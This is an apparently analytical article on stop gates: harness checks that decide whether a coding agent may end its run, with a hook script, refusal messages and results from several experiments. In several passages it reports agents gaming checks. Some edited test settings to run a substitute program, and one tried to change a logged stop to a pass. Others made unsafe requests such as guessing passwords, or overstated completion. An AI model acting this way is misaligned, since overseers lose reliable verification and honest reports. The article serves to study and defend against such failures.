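        record_approval(hash_project())
        answer = {}
    elif refusals_so_far() < 4:
        log_refusal(problems)
        answer = {"decision": "block", "reason": "\n".join(problems)}
    else:
        answer = {"continue": False,
                  "stopReason": "Not approved:\n" + "\n".join(problems)}
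except Exception as error:
    answer = {"continue": False,
              "stopReason": f"Checker failed, work not approved: {error}"}
print(json.dumps(answer))
```

The function "check_tests" compares the current files with the hashes in the latest test receipt, and "check_files_read" checks whether every line of the 40 files appears in the tool results. Each returns a list of problems. After four refusals, the script ends the run and shows the user which requirements are still unmet. The receipts, the refusal log and the approval record must be stored where the agent can't write.

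For the billing agent's first attempt to stop, the reason could read:

```text
Two completion conditions are unmet.

1. Tests. All 212 tests passed at call 57, but billing/rounding.py
   has changed since then. A full test run on the current files
   would settle this.

2. Coverage. Tool results contain the full text of 31 of the 40
   source files. The other nine are: [nine file paths].

If something prevents you from meeting a condition, report that
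condition as blocked and include the error you received.
```

The refusal message lists each unmet condition, the evidence the gate examined and the evidence still missing. A vaguer refusal, such as "tests not passing", could lead the agent to change correct code to fix a failure that doesn't exist, since nothing suggests that the tests would fail now. Khosravi and Huo's results also support specific refusals: telling one model which checks remained raised its average score from 30.1 to 45.5.

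A Claude Code hook can also keep the agent working by sending feedback as added context instead of a formal block. Anthropic recommends writing this context as factual statements, because text that resembles a system command can trigger the model's defenses against planted instructions. If the text exceeds 10,000 characters, the agent receives only a short preview and the location of a file with the rest, so a gate that pastes in a whole test log may leave the line the agent needs out of the preview.

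### Defective work or a broken checker

The last branch of the script treats every unexpected error as a fault in the checker, but the agent may have caused it. If the agent deleted a source file, for example, the hashing function might crash, and the script would end the run when it should have told the agent to restore the file.

Bhardwaj and colleagues address this problem with the distinction described earlier between "reject" and "incapacity", the verdict for when the gate can't judge the work. The error message alone isn't enough to determine which verdict applies. If a gate can't parse a JSON data file, the error is the same whether the agent wrote the file or the file contains the gate's own reference data.

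The gate instead assigns fault for an unreadable file based on who owns it. Before the run, the task's author lists the files that the agent may not change, mainly to prevent tampering. The gate uses the same list to determine ownership.

| Verdict | Example in the billing task | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | All required tests passed on the current files | The gate approves the condition |
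| Reject | The agent left a syntax error, so the tests cannot start | The agent gets the error and tries again |
| Incapacity | The gate's list of 212 test names is missing | The run stops and someone repairs the gate |

Before Bhardwaj and colleagues adopted this rule, 24 of their checkers reported that they could not run the check when the agent's own file was empty or malformed. An agent that wrote broken JSON lost its remaining attempts, even though the gate had already detected the mistake and could have returned an error message describing it.

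They prove that exactly one of the three verdicts always applies, but the proof assumes that every check finishes and that only a bad invocation or an unreadable protected file can prevent a judgment. Real checks also depend on things neither side is responsible for. If the billing tests time out, the agent may have written an endless loop, or the test database may be down. The company could run the same tests on the original program, which is known to pass. If that run times out too, the checker or its environment is probably at fault.

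Tools differ in how they treat a broken hook. For many events, a Claude Code user can set a hook to block the action whenever the hook fails. That setting has no effect on the Stop event, because blocking would send the agent back to work and the agent can't repair a hook that won't run. On this event, Claude Code also ignores exit code 2 if the hook's only output is an error message about a missing file. Python returns that code when it can't find a script, so a mistyped path could otherwise look like a refusal.

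Cursor's "failClosed" setting blocks an action when a hook crashes, times out or returns invalid data, but it is off by default. It might not help if Cursor doesn't receive the hook's refusal. In *Stop hook followup_message not captured on Windows*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that a stop hook had printed a valid follow-up message but Cursor's log showed an empty response, which is also what a hook returns when it isn't refusing anything.

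Anthropic's choice is sensible for ending a run, but it also lets a run end because the gate crashed. The billing script therefore writes an approval record for one exact version of the project, and the company's merge process should reject any version without one. The gate then fails closed even if the hook never starts, and the agent doesn't have to keep working on a problem it can't solve.

### Endings other than success

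Some conditions can't be met however long the agent works, so the harness needs an honest way to end the run without approval. Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness has four such endings. The agent may have used up its attempts, a person may still have to approve something, a safety switch may have stopped the run, or the gate may have been unable to judge. These endings describe the state of the run. The person who receives the work also needs to know what condition it is in:

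| Ending | Example in the billing task | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every condition holds | An approved version |
| Partial | The fix passes its tests, but no source requires the rounding mode | The saved fix and the unmet condition |
| Blocked | The source folder is read-only | The error, the attempted remedies and the access needed |
| Waiting for a decision | The request doesn't say whether to fix copies of the bug | The saved work and one question |
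| Not judged | The gate's list of tests is missing | Unapproved work and an alert for the gate's maintainer |

The harness should also leave the agent enough time to write the handoff. Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of the original time limit for this, so the agent's total time stays within what the user agreed to. With a limit of 60 minutes and a reserve of five, the agent would work for at most 55 minutes and have the last five to describe where it stopped. A gate that is already running may still finish late, because cutting it off would leave no verdict.

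In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of offering such an ending. They took 102 solvable repair tasks and added obstacles such as a read-only folder, a missing package or a fault that cleared after two tries. Eight models attempted the tasks with a limit of 80 steps. The basic tools already let an agent finish and mark its work as unverified. In half the runs, the researchers added an "escalate_to_human" tool and told the agent to use it for lasting obstacles it couldn't remove.

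With lasting obstacles, agents usually had enough evidence to stop by about the eighth step, with or without the tool. What changed was how they responded:

| After a lasting obstacle | Basic tools | With escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that used up the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

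The unsafe requests included guessing passwords, reading protected credentials and disabling tests. The researchers added the tool and the instructions together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The tool also led some agents to give up too early. In ten runs with a temporary fault, agents escalated without fixing anything, although the fault would have cleared on the next try. Nine of those runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. That drop was not statistically significant, but a gate should still check that the agent has retried a reasonable number of times before accepting an escalation.

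Some models rarely used the tool, including Qwen3-Coder 30B, which escalated in only 19.7% of runs with a lasting obstacle. Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the harness that looked for patterns in the recorded errors, such as a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change the file's permissions. When it found one, it reminded the agent to review what it could still do and gave it a partly completed request for help. On a separate set of tasks, this raised escalations from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then removed the obstacle after each accepted request, and the share of tasks eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The success rate on tasks without obstacles barely changed.

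A model judge found that 74.1% of the handoff messages contained enough information for someone to act on. Nearly all the others did not fully describe what the agent had finished and checked. The form probably contributed, because it had fields for the obstacle, the evidence, the attempted remedies, the help needed and the condition for resuming, but no separate field for completed work. Chen and colleagues recommend asking for saved changes, unfinished work and what the agent has verified. A harness could fill in much of this from its receipts.

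Sometimes a verifier should wait for more evidence instead of rejecting a claim. *GAMMA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that checks its models' claims against camera images. The verifier can admit a claim, correct it, reject it or defer it. In one example, a model reports that the robot has pressed a button, but the button is still visible in every frame. The verifier defers the claim, and the robot keeps trying to press the button. Once the button disappears under the gripper, the verifier admits the claim and the robot moves to its next step. If the evidence never appears, the episode fails when it reaches its step limit.

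Deferral would suit a billing test run that is still in progress, because a refusal then might lead the agent to change code that is about to pass. Claude Code's goal command similarly postpones its check while a background command is running. After 30 minutes, it is due to prompt the agent to say whether the background command is still making progress.

### Limiting the number of attempts

A limit of m attempts guarantees that a single step ends, provided that each attempt and each check finishes. Bhardwaj and colleagues also stop a step after a set number of attempts without progress. They measure progress from the gate's evidence, because an agent may report progress when nothing has changed. When they allowed ten attempts in total and three without progress, an agent that achieved nothing stopped after three. At the typical speed they measured, this saved about six minutes.

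The limit is harder to guarantee when a later failure can reopen an earlier step. Suppose the final invoice check fails, so the harness reopens the fix and every step that depends on it. Those steps need new attempts, but if every reopening resets their attempt counts, the limits on individual steps no longer limit the whole run.

Bhardwaj and colleagues solve this by setting one limit, R, on the number of repair rounds in the whole run. If step i allows mᵢ attempts, then

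total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

The added 1 counts the original pass. The billing company might divide its task into four steps:

| Step | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|
| Write a test that reproduces the bug | 2 |
| Fix the bug | 4 |
| Run all tests and check the 40 files | 3 |
| Write the report | 2 |

The limits add up to 11. With two repair rounds, the run can use at most (2 + 1) × 11 = 33 attempts. If both rounds reopen the fix and the two steps after it, but not the reproduction test, the true maximum is 11 + 2 × 9 = 29. The general formula gives a looser bound, but the company can calculate it before the run without knowing which steps will fail.

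R has to apply to the whole run. If each step had its own repair limit that reset every round, two steps could keep reopening each other forever. The harness should also count the rounds from its permanent log. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a version that kept the count in memory, restarting the program reset the count and the run never ended.

A limit on attempts guarantees only that the run stops. In one reported case, a loop used all its attempts and stopped, as proved, but the agent's program had been returning empty output throughout. The limit also doesn't cap how long each attempt takes or how much it costs, so the company still needs a limit on time or spending.

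### When another revision does more harm than good

Even when attempts remain, another revision may not be worth making. Let p be the chance that the current work is already correct. Let r be the repair rate, the chance that a revision fixes incorrect work, and h the damage rate, the chance that it breaks correct work. After one revision, the chance that the work is correct is

p′ = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

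The change is therefore

p′ − p = (1 − p)r − ph

This is negative when p > r / (r + h). Above that threshold, a revision is expected to lose more correct work than it gains.

The threshold depends heavily on the feedback. In Gao and colleagues' experiment on test reports, the larger model broke about 3% of correct programs when it received a current report and 25% when it received an outdated one. If the repair rate is 30% in both cases, the threshold is about 91% with the current report and 55% with the outdated one. Revising work that is 70% likely to be correct would then help with the current report and hurt with the outdated one.

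A refusal should change the estimate of p, by an amount that depends on how often the gate refuses sound work. Take the fixed check and the model judge from the earlier example. Both refuse 90% of defective work, but the fixed check refuses 2% of sound work and the judge refuses 30%. If 80% of submissions are sound, the chance that refused work is actually sound is

fixed check: (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 8%

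model judge: (0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 57%

Another revision is worth trying after a refusal from the fixed check. After a refusal from the judge, however, the work is more likely to be right than wrong, and a revision based on poor feedback would lower its expected correctness, so the harness should get better evidence, such as a new test or a person's opinion, before asking the agent to change anything.

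A team can estimate r and h from past runs by checking the work before and after each revision with tests the agent never saw. The rates may differ between the first revision and the fifth, because the easy repairs come first. The calculation also assumes that the new version replaces the old one. If the harness keeps both and can reliably pick the better one, a harmful revision only wastes time.

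### Pressure to pass and honest reporting

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may already reward apparent success. A gate gives an agent another reason to make its work look finished. If a company later trains its agents on the gate's verdicts, the training will reward any false statement that the gate can't detect.

The pressure can affect agents' actions as well as their reports. In the runs with lasting obstacles, every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it needed help. Some agents altered a test settings file so that the tests would run a substitute program instead of the locked source file. A gate that checked only whether the tests passed could have accepted the result. Agents made fewer unsafe requests when they could escalate, which suggests that having an honest alternative relieves some of the pressure.

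OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem through training. According to its GPT-5 system card, the company rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it couldn't complete impossible tasks, and reported an improvement over the earlier o3. The later GPT-5.6 models still rarely admitted the gaps in their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews.

This doesn't show that the training failed, because the later models faced tasks that called for a different kind of admission. An agent that admits failing an impossible task gives up nothing it could have achieved, but an agent that admits leaving files unread in a long review could have read them, and the admission may lead to a refusal and more work.

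A badly designed gate can make this worse. Suppose the billing gate looked for unread files only by searching the final report for phrases such as "did not open". It would refuse an agent that admitted the gap and pass one that hid it. If the gate instead counts the files from the receipts, both agents get the same refusal, so an agent gains nothing by hiding the gap. The company can also require the report to match the record before accepting a partial ending, so an agent that can't finish has to describe its work accurately before it can stop.

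## What experiments with stop gates found

Several 2026 projects ran agents with and without a stop gate, or compared stopping rules on the same recorded runs. The numbers that matter in each are how much bad work the gate let through and how much good work the agents still finished.

### A certificate before stopping

Liu's Evidence-Carrying Termination, the gate described earlier, requires an agent to submit a certificate before it may finish. Suppose a user asks for the northern region's total sales in March, and the region has three stores. A contract set before the run, which the agent doesn't write, lists the required answer (one total), the permitted calculation (a sum), the region and dates the evidence must cover, and the number of results the agent must cite (three). The agent looks up each store's sales and gets 120, 80 and 95. It then submits a certificate giving 295 as the sum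 of those three results.

Ordinary code checks the certificate in a fixed order. At the first failure, it returns "continue" with a reason:

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The certificate's hashes match this task and this record of tool results | The certificate belongs to another run |
| Every required answer is present | The agent gives no total |
| Every cited result exists, and its tool call succeeded | The query for the third store returned an error |
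| The results have the right number, region and dates | One figure is for February |
| The contract permits the calculation | The agent reports an average |
| Repeating the calculation gives the same value | The agent writes 259 |

The last check works because the permitted calculations, such as sums, ratios and rankings, come from a short fixed list. The gate couldn't check an explanation of why sales fell.

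Liu first tested the gate on 36 synthetic tasks, each saved at the point where the agent tries to stop. Every task had one sound version and eight versions with a planted fault, such as a missing answer, a figure altered after the agent retrieved it, or a citation to a result that doesn't exist.

| Stopping rule | Faulty versions approved (of 288) | Sound versions refused (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple critic | 252 | 0 |
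| Model judge reading the full transcript | 56 | 18 |
| Comparison with the correct final answers | 144 | 0 |
| Liu's gate | 0 | 0 |

The simple critic came from an existing agent system. It can call a model, but its permissive built-in rules decided every case here, so the 252 approvals don't measure a model's judgment. The judge that read the full transcript, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is a fairer comparison. It approved 19% of the faulty versions and refused half of the sound ones.

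In the third row, even a check that had the correct answers approved half of the faulty versions, presumably because a fault such as a forged citation can leave the answer correct. An unsafe completion in Liu's sense is therefore one that the record doesn't support, even if the answer is right.

Liu planted faults that matched the gate's own checks, as the paper acknowledges, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Removing one check at a time was more informative. Without the check for required answers, the gate approved all 36 versions with a missing answer, and without the check that repeats the calculation, it approved all 36 with an altered figure. Removing the scope check let through only 12 of 36, because other checks caught the rest. Removing the check for failed tool calls or the one for forged citations made no difference, because other checks caught all of those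 faults. None of the planted faults involved a forbidden calculation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the check for forbidden calculations is needed.

A saved version can't show how an agent responds to a refusal, so Liu also ran a live test with 24 new tasks. Each began once with all the evidence in place and once with some missing but obtainable. The agent could make up to four decisions and three more tool calls. Liu ran every combination three times under four stopping rules, one of which was the simple critic inside its full controller, which allows one attempt at recovery. The main analysis covers 22 of the tasks:

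| Stopping rule | Premature stops (of 66 runs with missing evidence) | Supported completions (of all 132 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple critic | 47 | 84 |
| Critic with its controller | 40 | 92 |
| Model judge reading the full transcript | 18 | 64 |
| Liu's gate | 0 | 97 |

Compared with the controller, the gate eliminated 40 premature stops but added only five supported completions. All 132 of the controller's runs ended in either a premature stop (40) or a supported completion (92), while 35 runs under Liu's gate ended in neither. The gate therefore mostly turned false finishes into unfinished runs. This is still useful because the user then knows that the work isn't done. Liu aimed to show only that the gate would not reduce supported completions by more than 10 percentage points, and the gate met that target.

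The gate added about 0.9 decisions per run to the controller's average of 1.09, along with 4,653 tokens, 2.3 seconds and a quarter of a cent. On three kinds of fault outside the original eight, it allowed no premature stops in 18 runs, while the controller allowed six. This is mild evidence that the gate catches more than the faults in the first test, although Liu chose these faults too. All the tasks had answers that code could recompute and a contract that someone had already written correctly, which is true of few requests to a coding agent.

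### Stopping rules for code repair

Gao and colleagues tested gates on short Python functions, where running tests is the natural check. They had the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 revise 30 faulty functions three times each, whether or not a revision had already succeeded. They repeated this five times with each of six kinds of feedback, which gave 900 recorded runs. They then worked out where different stopping rules would have ended each run. A rule accepts the first revision that satisfies it, or nothing if none of the three does.

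The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Stopping rule | Correct work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Nothing accepted | Wrong share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model declares the work done | 633 | 265 | 2 | 29.5% |
| The model declares it done and the visible tests pass | 700 | 17 | 183 | 2.4% |
| The model declares it done and a second, withheld set of tests passes | 700 | 0 | 200 | 0% |
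| The 14B version of Qwen2.5 approves | 682 | 33 | 185 | 4.6% |

The tests that the model could see prevented 248 of the 265 wrong completions. They also raised the number of correct completions by 67, because the model could try again to fix its program after a refusal. The other 181 runs ended with nothing accepted.

The researchers' definition of correct work favors both test gates. A program had to pass the visible tests, the withheld tests and a third, hidden set, so any program that failed either gate's tests was wrong by definition. The withheld and hidden tests also came from the same collection, which makes a perfect score for the withheld tests easier to achieve. The 2.4% is uncertain because the experiment used only 30 functions, and its 95% interval runs from 0% to 7.7%.

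A passing test is weaker evidence of correct code in larger programs. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which the newer Qwen3.6-27B tried to repair real software projects and passed a test it had chosen to run. In about half of them, the agent had run the file or module that contained the benchmark's hidden tests, yet 28% of the patches from those runs failed the hidden tests. However, refusing the faulty patches would often have helped little. In one agent system, 25% to 34% of the runs that passed a self-chosen test did so with a faulty patch, but only 2% to 6% later reached a working one.

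One of Gao and colleagues' stricter rules rejected correct work for no measurable benefit. A gate that required the 14B model's approval and a pass on the withheld tests accepted 76.9% of runs, none of them wrong. Also requiring the revision to be based on current feedback lowered acceptance to 38.4%. Half of the runs had received outdated feedback or none by design, so much of this loss was built into the experiment. But the rule still rejected correct programs because of how the model had arrived at them, when rerunning the tests on the finished programs would have shown whether they were correct.

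### The live comparison and the repository tests

In replays of old runs, the model is never told that the gate refused its work, so Gao and colleagues ran a live comparison on 27 of the functions, starting from both correct and incorrect programs. In half of the 540 runs, every readable patch replaced the current program. In the other half, a patch had to pass the withheld tests first, and the harness kept the last good version.

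The gate had to meet two conditions, which the researchers had set in advance, and it met neither. It did not reduce wrong completions, and it reduced correct ones by more than the 5 percentage points allowed.

| Outcome | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that stayed correct | 122 of 135 | 135 of 135 |
| Incorrect programs repaired | 100 of 135 | 93 of 135 |
| Wrong work accepted as complete | 1 of 270 | 0 of 270 |
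| Correct work accepted as complete | 219 of 270 | 211 of 270 |

The gate had almost nothing to prevent, because only one of the 48 ungated runs that ended with a wrong program counted as a completion. Correct completions were 3 points lower with the gate, and the interval extended to a loss of 8.5 points, so the researchers couldn't rule out a loss larger than their limit. But by the counts in the first two rows, slightly more gated runs than ungated runs ended with a correct program (228 versus 222). The gate seems to have protected correct programs while making it harder to get them accepted.

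The researchers then tested four open-weight models, with 14 billion to roughly 80 billion parameters, on 24 historical bugs in nine Python projects. Each model made 288 attempts, half with a gate and half without, with up to 15 actions per attempt. Only 27 of the 1,152 attempts ended in an accepted completion (5, 12, 6 and 4 for the four models). Nearly all the other attempts that the researchers describe ran out of actions.

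With the gate, the four models produced 13 correct completions and six wrong ones, compared with four of each without it. Neither increase is good evidence about gates. All six wrong completions with the gate came from one model on two tasks, where the gate's own tests passed incorrect patches. The gated runs also had an extra way to finish, because the harness could accept a saved version that the agent had never submitted. When the researchers varied the parts of the gate separately with one of the models, no effect was statistically significant.

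The models were small, and the Qwen2.5 versions were already two years old. Current coding agents finish far more repository tasks, so the low completion rates probably reflect the models and the 15-action limit more than the gate. The experiment therefore can't show how a gate would affect an agent that usually finishes its tasks.

### Advice from a reviewer and approval by a reviewer

Neither project separates the value of a check from the value of enforcing it. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, July 2026) came closer to doing so. Its system moves coding work through stages such as "reviewed", "tested" and "done", and allows each move only when fresh evidence, tied to the current source code, satisfies that stage's gate.

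Researchers injected a fault in 1,800 cases for each type of loop and counted how often the loop turned it into work that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. This happened 31 times in a plain loop, 14 times in a loop with a reviewer, and twice in a loop where the reviewer had to approve the work before it could advance. The planned comparison, between the plain loop and the one that required approval, showed a difference of 1.6 percentage points, with an interval of 0.8 to 2.5.

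Huang and colleagues' counts suggest that adding a reviewer and making its approval compulsory both helped, although they associate the gain with the compulsory step. The reviewer's advice accounts for 17 of the 29 cases avoided, and compulsory approval for the other 12. Compulsory approval seems to avoid more cases per extra token, because the Proof-or-Stop project page reports nearly the same token use with and without enforcement. A team that already uses a reviewer could therefore make its approval binding with few extra tokens.

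The gate prevented about one bad result in every 62 cases, a small absolute benefit. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much sound work the gate delayed, which these counts don't measure. The 1,800 cases also came from only 24 tasks and one model family, so they provide much less independent evidence than 1,800 unrelated cases would.

The researchers tested the mechanism separately. They tried 18 kinds of tampering with bundles of signed receipts, and the verifier rejected them all. The loop's engine also passed all ten of its test scenarios without falsely reporting "done". Like Liu's planted faults, these tests show that the code handles the problems its designers thought of.

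Huang and colleagues also used the system on their own project, where reviews produced 1,007 findings across 565 units of work. According to the project page, independent review uncovered 93% of the findings in one subset while the author's own tests were passing. This supports having a second check, but the project had no ungated version for comparison.

### A gate that nothing passed

*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports what can happen when a similar design is too strict. In this system, a single program records all progress and accepts a report or review only if its identifiers and hashes match the current task, version and reviewer. The researchers tested the system on 20 bug reports from real software projects, allowing 30 minutes for each attempt, including the time the gate took.

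| Arrangement | Patches that passed hidden tests | Runs that the gate closed as complete |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 | No gate |
| Agent with a reviewer | 11 of 19 | No gate |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

The gate approved nothing, so it never approved wrong work, but it also left seven correct patches unapproved. On the 19 tasks where both LoopSkill and the ordinary agent had a valid score, the ordinary agent solved six that LoopSkill did not, and LoopSkill solved none that the ordinary agent had missed.

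Most of the problems were administrative. In eight runs, the agent's report did not match the format or hashes that the gate required, sometimes after the agent had produced a patch. Six runs failed during setup, often over a task identifier, and three got stuck recovering messages that the system had already sent. The other two broke rules on procedure or file access. Agents had to choose among several kinds of hash and copy the right one into a strict form. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the software should fill in such values. The billing company's script avoids this problem because the harness writes the receipts instead of the agent.

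The results are exploratory. The researchers cut the study from 140 planned runs to 60 after seeing some of the outcomes. They also can't show how much of the loss came from the gate's rules and how much from this implementation. But zero completions in 19 attempts is a clear enough failure, and reporting only the gate's false approvals would not have revealed it.

### Telling agents to verify

Telling an agent to check its work takes much less work than building a gate, but in four cases in Moreira's study of the eight-phase development method, an instruction without a gate failed to change what the agent did. Two of these cases led Moreira to discard a project. In earlier projects, agents had to write a document showing which risks they had reviewed and then mark that step complete. They always marked the step complete, but the document was almost always missing.

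Moreira also observed a working gate become advisory in the version for GitHub's Copilot. It had the same phases and instructions as the other versions, but Copilot offered no hooks at the time, so most of the enforcement could not run. The model began generating claims that it had met the conditions, with no external check on whether it had. Moreira withdrew that version in May 2026. A version for local models also lacked hooks, but its server could still block a project from advancing, and it stayed available. These are one developer's observations of their own product, without a controlled comparison.

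*Mingbird* (2026), which describes a harness for small open models, offers a more direct test. Its harness uses software to check whether a task is complete. The researchers reran 18 tasks with every harness in the comparison, adding an instruction to reread the task, check every required file and keep working if anything was missing. The other harnesses still trailed Mingbird's average score by 0.49 to 0.77. In another test on the same tasks, Mingbird's full version averaged 0.861. The harnesses also differ in other ways, so the completion checks can't be credited with the whole gap.

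Models can also find reasons to break a written rule. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), the model coordinating the work was told to stop under certain conditions. Instead, it recorded a reason for continuing and carried on, and once tried to change a logged stop to a pass. The paper recommends having the tools enforce the stop so that the model can't bypass or edit it.

As a compromise, some harnesses show the agent a reminder only when it tries to finish. In their study of agent harnesses, Zhang and colleagues tested one version that reminds the agent to run what it changed, read the output and exit code, and report the work as "unverified" if it can't run it. The harness then accepts the next attempt to stop, whatever the agent did in between. The agent gets the instruction when it is most likely to need it, but it still decides when to stop.

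The largest test of verification instructions is in *agentic testing*, by the programmer Dan Luu. In September 2026, Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol write a program for Zstd, a data compression format, under 26 different prompts. Most named a testing technique or tool, such as property-based testing, which checks a general rule on many generated inputs. Luu ran each prompt 80 times at each of two effort levels and measured how often the program passed every hidden test. The prompt with no added instructions scored well above average. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher, but Luu attributes the difference to chance.

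The agents usually used the technique, but only superficially. In all 160 QuickCheck runs, they used the property-based testing library, but in 63 they checked just one property. In some runs with a formal verification tool, the agent "proved" a statement that merely repeated the proof's assumptions. Zstd requires a program to read some data in the reverse of the order it was written. Agents often got this wrong, and their tests sometimes missed the mistake because the test data was the same in both directions.

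Asking for an audit after the work was finished had a similar result. Agents did the audit in 152 of 160 runs, and in 151 they reported a problem and changed the code, but on average these programs were about as good as those written without the instruction. *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, a later version of the post, reports similar results for an email protocol, with 40 runs per prompt. Luu warns against reading much into the exact ranking of the prompts.

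None of Luu's runs had a stop gate, so they don't show that a gate would have improved the results. A gate that only required a property-based test to exist and pass would have approved many of these faulty programs. To catch the reversed data, the gate would need a test whose data differs in the two directions, preferably written by someone other than the agent.

Instructions help when they give the agent information it lacks, such as the exact target and deadline in the storage experiments or the option to hand over a blocked task in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A general request to verify gives the agent no new information.

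### Comparing the results

The experiments that counted both kinds of outcome can be set side by side:

| Comparison | Wrong or unsupported work accepted, without and with the gate | Sound work accepted, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, live test against the controller | 40 and 0 of 66 | 92 and 97 of 132 |
| Gao and colleagues, replay with visible tests | 265 and 17 of 900 | 633 and 700 of 900 |
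| Gao and colleagues, live comparison | 1 and 0 of 270 | 219 and 211 of 270 |
| Gao and colleagues, repository tests | 4 and 6 of 576 | 4 and 13 of 576 |

Stop gates blocked most false finishes when agents often finished too early and the gate had a good check. The results in Proof-or-Stop are consistent with this. The amount of sound work changed much less, which makes sense because a refusal gives an agent another chance but doesn't make it more capable. Agents that could repair their work used the extra attempt to do so, and the rest ended without approval.

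Averaging these rates would be a mistake because they count different failures and have different denominators. Liu counts unsupported answers, even correct ones, while Gao and colleagues count programs that fail tests. The replay's 29.5% is a share of accepted work, while the 31 cases in Proof-or-Stop are out of all cases with an injected fault.

The designers also chose how often problems would occur. Liu's simple critic approved seven of the eight planted faults in every task, a rate of 87.5%. The same critic would have had a rate of 100% if Liu had left out the one fault it didn't approve, and zero if Liu had tested only that fault. In the live test, Liu set up half of the runs to begin with missing evidence. The controller's 40 premature stops are 61% of those runs but 30% of all the runs.

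The experiments also used different baselines. Liu compared the gate with permissive rules, Gao and colleagues' replay compared tests with a small model's unchecked claims, and Huang and colleagues started with a loop that went wrong in under 2% of cases. There are far more errors for a gate to prevent in the first two settings than in the third. The billing company can reasonably expect a gate that reruns its 212 tests to block some false claims of completion, but it can't predict how many from these percentages.

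## Measuring a gate's errors

To predict how its own gate will perform, the billing company needs to know how often the gate accepts defective work, how often it refuses sound work, and what share of the work it receives is defective. The first two are properties of the gate, but the share of defective work depends on the agent and its tasks, so it can change even if the gate doesn't.

### Two error rates

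The false-pass rate, a, is the share of defective submissions that the gate accepts. The false-refusal rate, b, is the share of sound submissions that it refuses. If a gate accepts 10 of 100 defective submissions and refuses 5 of 100 sound ones, then a = 0.10 and b = 0.05.

A useless gate can look perfect on either rate alone. A gate that refuses everything has a = 0, and one that accepts everything has b = 0.

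People who write gates probably know less about b. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six defects in their own checkers by reading the code and trying inputs by hand. Four let bad work through, and the documentation already described three of those. The other two rejected sound work, such as a commit message with a "!" marking a breaking change, and the documentation mentioned neither. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the researchers plausibly suggest that people writing a check think about the bad work it might miss and not about sound work in an unexpected form.

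### How much accepted work is defective

The people who use the accepted work care about a different number, the share of it that is defective. This depends on d, the share of submissions that are defective before the gate. Of all submissions, a share ad is defective and passes, and a share (1 − b)(1 − d) is sound and passes. Therefore

defective share of accepted work = ad / (ad + (1 − b)(1 − d))

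Here is what the gate with a = 0.10 and b = 0.05 would do with 1,000 submissions:

| | d = 0.30 | d = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Defective work accepted | 30 | 2 |
| Sound work accepted | 665 | 931 |
| Defective work refused | 270 | 18 |
| Sound work refused | 35 | 49 |
| Defective share of accepted work | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| Mistaken share of refusals | 11% | 73% |

In the second column, almost all accepted work is sound, but 98% of the submitted work was sound before the gate checked it. Nearly three in four refusals are mistaken, and engineers who notice this may start overriding the gate.

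*Odds Law* (2026) gives the same result in a more usable form. When a gate accepts work, the odds that the work is sound increase by a factor of (1 − b)/a, which is 9.5 here. With d = 0.30, the odds rise from 7 to 3 up to about 22 to 1. Halving a would double the factor to 19, while eliminating every false refusal would raise it only to 10. To improve accepted work, a team should therefore reduce a first, since reducing b mainly saves time. The formula assumes that the gate catches the agent's real defects as often as it caught the defects used to measure a, but real defects may be subtler.

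The company can estimate d from the gate's pass rate, p, once it knows a and b. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from 1978 to model judges. Rearranged for a gate, it is

d = (1 − b − p) / (1 − a − b)

If the gate passes 69.5% of submissions, d = 0.255 / 0.85 = 0.30, so an estimated 30% of submissions are defective. When defects are rare, a small error in b changes the estimate substantially. At a pass rate of 93.3%, the estimated share of defective submissions is 3.1% if b is 4%, 2% if b is 5%, and 0.8% if b is 6%.

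Measuring the error rates precisely takes a fair amount of human labeling. For a judge with a = 0.30, b = 0.10 and a pass rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labeled examples to get a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide, even with unlimited judged submissions.

### Repeated attempts

A refused agent usually tries again, which gives the gate another chance to make a mistake. If an agent makes m different defective submissions and the gate's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

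1 − (1 − a)^m

With a = 0.10, this probability is 27% for three submissions and 65% for ten. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a reported error rate usually leaves out m, the number of submissions allowed. Two teams could use the same agent and gate, with one allowing a single submission and the other allowing ten, and produce approval records that look identical.

Late passes are also less trustworthy than early ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows that as refusals accumulate, the tasks still open are increasingly those the agent can't do. Suppose 300 of 1,000 tasks are beyond the agent and it solves the other 700 on the first attempt. With one attempt per task, 4.3% of accepted work is defective, as in the table. With three different attempts at each impossible task, about 81 defective versions pass, which is over 10% of accepted work even if the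 gate eventually accepts all 700 sound versions. Real agents also use extra attempts to repair their work, so this is a reason to limit extra attempts rather than forbid them.

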